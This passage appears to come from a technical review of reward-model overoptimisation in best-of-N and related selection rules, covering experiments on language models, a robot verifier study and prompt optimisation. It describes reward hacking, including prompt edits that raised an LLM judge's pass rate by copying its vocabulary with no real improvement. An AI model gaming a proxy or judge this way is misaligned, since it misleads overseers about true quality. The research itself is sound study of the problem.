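In tests with Mistral-7B, the pessimistic rule overoptimised less than best-of-N over a range of β values, but it usually needed a well-chosen β to avoid overoptimisation completely. Huang and colleagues also compared the two rules on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, using 128 prompts and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but the results were too noisy to show which rule did better.

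### Evidence that errors depend on quality

The drops below the starting accuracy also suggest that a reward model's errors can depend on the true reward. Suppose that, on each question, the score is the true reward plus an error with the same distribution for right and wrong answers. A right answer then needs a smaller error than a wrong one to exceed any threshold, so it is at least as likely to exceed it. Best-of-N is a mixture of threshold rules, so with independent errors it could never make the answers less accurate than no selection, however heavy the tail of the errors.

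But accuracy fell in nine of the 11 combinations with OASST. Five of the drops are larger than two standard errors, and the two clearest, for Phi-3-Mini and Mistral-7B on GSM8K, are five and six standard errors. So on at least some questions, wrong answers must be more likely than right ones to get very high scores. This supports Kwa and colleagues' view that dependence between error and true reward is the most likely cause of overoptimisation. Heavy tails may add to the harm, but they can't produce these drops by themselves.

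### Best-of-Tails against fixed rules

Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails, which sets the shape of its weights separately for each prompt, on Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3-3B and Mistral-7B, with the same four reward models and the same three benchmarks. They also tested it with a small Pythia model on AlpacaFarm, a set of open-ended instructions, for a total of 40 combinations. For each combination, they repeatedly doubled N from 1 to 1,024 and plotted the true reward against the proxy reward.

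Almost all the results are curves without numbers. Hsu and colleagues read them as showing that true reward often peaks and then falls under best-of-N and soft best-of-N, while the proxy reward keeps rising. The pessimistic rule stops improving early. Best-of-Tails reaches higher peaks than the pessimistic rule and avoids most of the later decline.

The advantage of Best-of-Tails varies with the combination of language model, reward model and benchmark. Hsu and colleagues report that it outperforms all the other rules for Mistral-7B with Gemma-RM on MATH. It performs like best-of-N for Llama-3-3B with Llama-RM on MMLU, and like the pessimistic rule for Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-RM on GSM8K.

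The early plateau of the pessimistic rule is weak evidence about pessimism in general, because Hsu and colleagues leave out the threshold that lets the rule select strongly. Without it, the weights can raise the expected score by at most the variance of the scores divided by their mean. If the scores for a prompt average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the limit is 0.0125, an eighth of a standard deviation, whatever N is.

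An appendix by Hsu and colleagues measures distortion by plotting the proxy reward against the KL, chi-squared and Tsallis divergences. They report that Best-of-Tails earns more proxy reward than the pessimistic rule at the same distortion. This is impossible for the chi-squared divergence on a single prompt with many samples, because linear weights without a threshold are the efficient weights for any E[v²] they can reach. The reported advantage could come from the limited number of samples, or from averaging over prompts, because Best-of-Tails spreads its distortion among them differently. Neither explanation would mean that its weights are more efficient for a given prompt.

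In tests of Gemma-2-2B with ArmoRM on GSM8K, Hsu and colleagues also varied κ₀, the reference value that controls how readily the algorithm becomes conservative. An intermediate value, near the median tail estimate, gave the highest true reward. Changing κ₀ affects all prompts at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether adapting to each prompt helps.

### Locating the peak

In their first experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt from TL;DR, a summarisation dataset, and used a reward model based on Pythia-1.4B as the proxy to score them. They then defined an artificial true reward that equalled the proxy except among the highest-scoring answers, where it fell as the proxy rose. By changing the size of this group, they could control where the proxy went wrong.

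The true reward under best-of-N rose and then fell, as the theory predicts for such a fault. It also rose and then fell under *best-of-Poisson*, a variant that draws N at random before each selection, with an average the developer sets. Its weights are very close to exponential ones, so randomising N does not by itself protect against the fall.

When the fault covered only the top 5% of answers, soft best-of-N at its best temperature gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N once N reached about 50. At that N, best-of-N returns one of the faulty answers 92% of the time. Here too, only soft best-of-N was tuned. Using a smaller N would also have avoided much of best-of-N's loss, and HedgeTune, the paper's search method, also found that N.

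The second experiment used trained proxies. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, served as the true reward and labelled pairs of answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 of these pairs, with either none or 25% of the labels flipped. They did 32 training runs, one for each combination of four training-set sizes, two noise levels and four random seeds. They then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts.

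In some runs, the true reward rose and then fell, and tuning N or the temperature let the developer stop at the peak. In others, the proxy disagreed with the true reward from the start, so the best choice was not to select at all and tuning gained nothing. Tuning used true scores in these runs, so a developer without them should expect smaller gains.

### Robots with a faulty verifier

*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* studies robot control rather than text. A robot model called π0.5 proposes up to 75 short sequences of movements, and a physics simulator predicts the result of each. A verifier scores the predictions for safety and progress, the robot carries out the first five steps of the highest-scoring sequence, and the process repeats. The test covers 60 simulated tasks, with ten attempts at each.

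The experimenters added three kinds of error to the verifier. The first was random noise of 10 cm in the predicted positions of objects. The other two made the simulated arm respond too weakly or too strongly to commands. The experimenters also ran the correct simulator, so they could compare a chosen movement's proxy score with its score from a perfect verifier.

Averaged over all tasks and errors, going from 1 candidate to 75 still helped when the verifiers were faulty. The share of attempts that succeeded without a safety violation rose from 43.8% to 47.0%, about half of the gain with the perfect verifier, which reached 49.8%. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% of attempts, only about a fifth of the reduction with the perfect verifier, which reached 4.5%.

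The examples of reversal come from smaller groups that the experimenters chose after seeing the results. In the hardest tasks involving simulated human hands, safe success fell from 82% at N = 30 to 70% at N = 75 when the simulated arm over-responded. With 18 attempts per task instead of ten, it fell similarly, from 77% to 64%. The average proxy score also fell in this group, so a task that involved placing a frying pan is a clearer case of the proxy rising while the true reward falls. Between N = 5 and N = 75, the proxy score of the chosen movements rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their correct score fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed this task with the noisy verifier, but always did with the perfect one at larger N.

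A further analysis shows why a safety filter may not help. At the same saved decision points, the experimenters considered only movements that the noisy verifier predicted to be safe, and chose the one with the most predicted progress. The number of choices that were in fact unsafe rose from 95 at N = 5 to 161 at N = 75. A filter can't remove these, because it relies on the same mistaken predictions. Part of the increase may have arisen because the experimenters excluded decisions at which no candidate looked safe. They excluded 268 at N = 5 and none at N = 75, and the excluded decisions may well have been the more dangerous ones.

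### How little soft selection helped the robots

The experimenters also replaced best-of-N with soft selection at N = 75 and tested four strengths. The table gives the best strength for each kind of error.

| Verifier error | Safe success, best-of-75 | Safe success, soft | Violations, best-of-75 | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
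| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |

The measured gains in safe success are between 1.3 and 4.4 percentage points, but the true gains may be smaller. Each success rate comes from 600 attempts, which gives a standard error of about 2 percentage points if the attempts are independent. Because of the winner's curse, the highest-scoring of four equally good settings would then look about 2 points better than it is.

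Soft selection with either arm error also did better than hard selection with the perfect verifier, which reached 49.8%. This difference could be due to chance. It could also arise because even the perfect verifier is a proxy for safe success, since it scores only the next five steps of a task that can take 200. A comparison with the perfect verifier can therefore show the effect of the arm errors, but not the effect of scoring so few steps.

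Reweighting the safety and progress scores was no more reliable. Weights fitted using the correct simulator raised safe success slightly, from 52.3% to 53.9%, when the arm over-responded, but lowered it from 54.2% to 48.8% when the arm under-responded. When positions were noisy, the fitted weight on safety was zero, and both successes and violations increased.

The errors in this experiment are artificial, so learned scores may fail differently. According to the same paper, Bakshi and Bose (2026) found that planning with rewards learned from human preferences could cut a robot's true return by up to 76%. In their tests, best-of-N with such a reward could also do worse than taking a single action.

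### Prompts as a third way to optimise

Developers can also optimise a system by rewriting its permanent instructions and keeping the versions that score best. Wahi describes a deployed system in which a language-model judge rated explanations of defects. Revised instructions raised the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision in identifying defects didn't change. In a separate incident, faulty labels led the optimisation to remove correct compliance rules from the instructions.

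These single observations show that a large proxy gain can come without any gain in the quality that matters. They can't show where overoptimisation begins, because no curve was measured. Limiting the length of a prompt edit doesn't limit distortion in the way that N does because, as Wahi points out, one added line can change a model's behaviour a great deal, while a long addition may change little.

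Wahi compares training, selection and prompting by calculating their exact effects for the model with five possible outputs described earlier. None of the three methods is always the safest, because the result depends on which output the proxy overrates. A method that can move far from the reference policy may move towards outputs that the proxy scores correctly, whereas a small change can be enough to favour a common output with a wrong score. Distance alone therefore doesn't determine harm, but the calculation can't show which faults are common in practice.

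### What the experiments measure

Most of these experiments test whether the true reward falls as selection gets stronger. Far fewer of their measurements relate to the theory's central quantities: the distortion, the size of the errors and the bound that combines them.

| Experiment | Source of the outputs | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | Language model, 1.2 billion parameters | Reward models, 3 million to 3 billion | Reward model, 6 billion |
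| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | Language models, 2 to 7 billion | Reward models, 1.4 to 8 billion | Mainly correct answers |
| Khalaf and colleagues, 2025, trained proxies | Language model, 1.4 billion | Reward models, 44 million | Reward model, 7 billion |
| Hsu and colleagues, 2026 | Language models, 1.4 to 7 billion | Reward models, 1.4 to 8 billion | Correct answers or a reward model |
| Robot experiment, 2026 | Robot model π0.5 | Simulator with added errors | Correct simulator; safe success |

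The 2025 and 2026 experiments mostly used language models and reward models from 2023 and 2024. Hsu and colleagues also used the same four reward models on the same benchmarks as Huang and colleagues, so the two sets of results are not independent. Together, they are good evidence about those four reward models, but weaker evidence about larger or newer ones.

For best-of-N, the distortion doesn't have to be measured, because E[v²] can be calculated from N when ties are rare. At N = 8,192, √E[v²] is 64, so the distortion term in the bound is 64ε, where ε is the RMS error. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, this term exceeds the largest possible loss unless ε is below 0.016. The benchmark results at this N can therefore neither contradict nor confirm the bound.

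Measuring ε is harder, because reward models have no natural scale. Correlation avoids this problem, but it can be a poor summary for tasks with right and wrong answers. Suppose a language model answers correctly half of the time and a reward model ranks every right answer above every wrong one. Best-of-N then cannot reduce accuracy. Yet if we convert the scores to quantiles, their correlation with correctness is only 0.87. Given only this correlation, the bound that is exact for best-of-2 does not guarantee any gain beyond N = 21.

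Of these experiments, the robot study comes closest to testing the distortion bound, because it reports both the proxy score and the correct score of the selected movements. With noisy positions and N = 75, the proxy score averaged 0.190 and the correct score averaged 0.020, a difference of 0.170. If the errors averaged about zero before selection, this difference is Cov(v, error), the loss that the theory limits.

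The spread of scores among the candidates at one decision gives an estimate of the standard deviation of the errors. This spread was 0.110 with noisy positions and about 0.024 with either arm error. If the correct scores vary about as much as those under the arm errors, the errors from noisy positions have a standard deviation between 0.086 and 0.134. For best-of-75, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives an upper bound of 0.5 to 0.8 on the loss, three to five times the measured loss. If the errors have Gaussian-like tails, the KL bound is 0.22 to 0.35, which is much closer.

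This rough check of a single condition agrees with the slow growth of losses in Gao and colleagues' fits, where the harmful term also followed the KL divergence. However, it applies to only one decision at a time. An attempt can contain 40 decisions, each of which affects the next, so even an accurate bound for one decision gives no useful limit on how often the robot succeeds.
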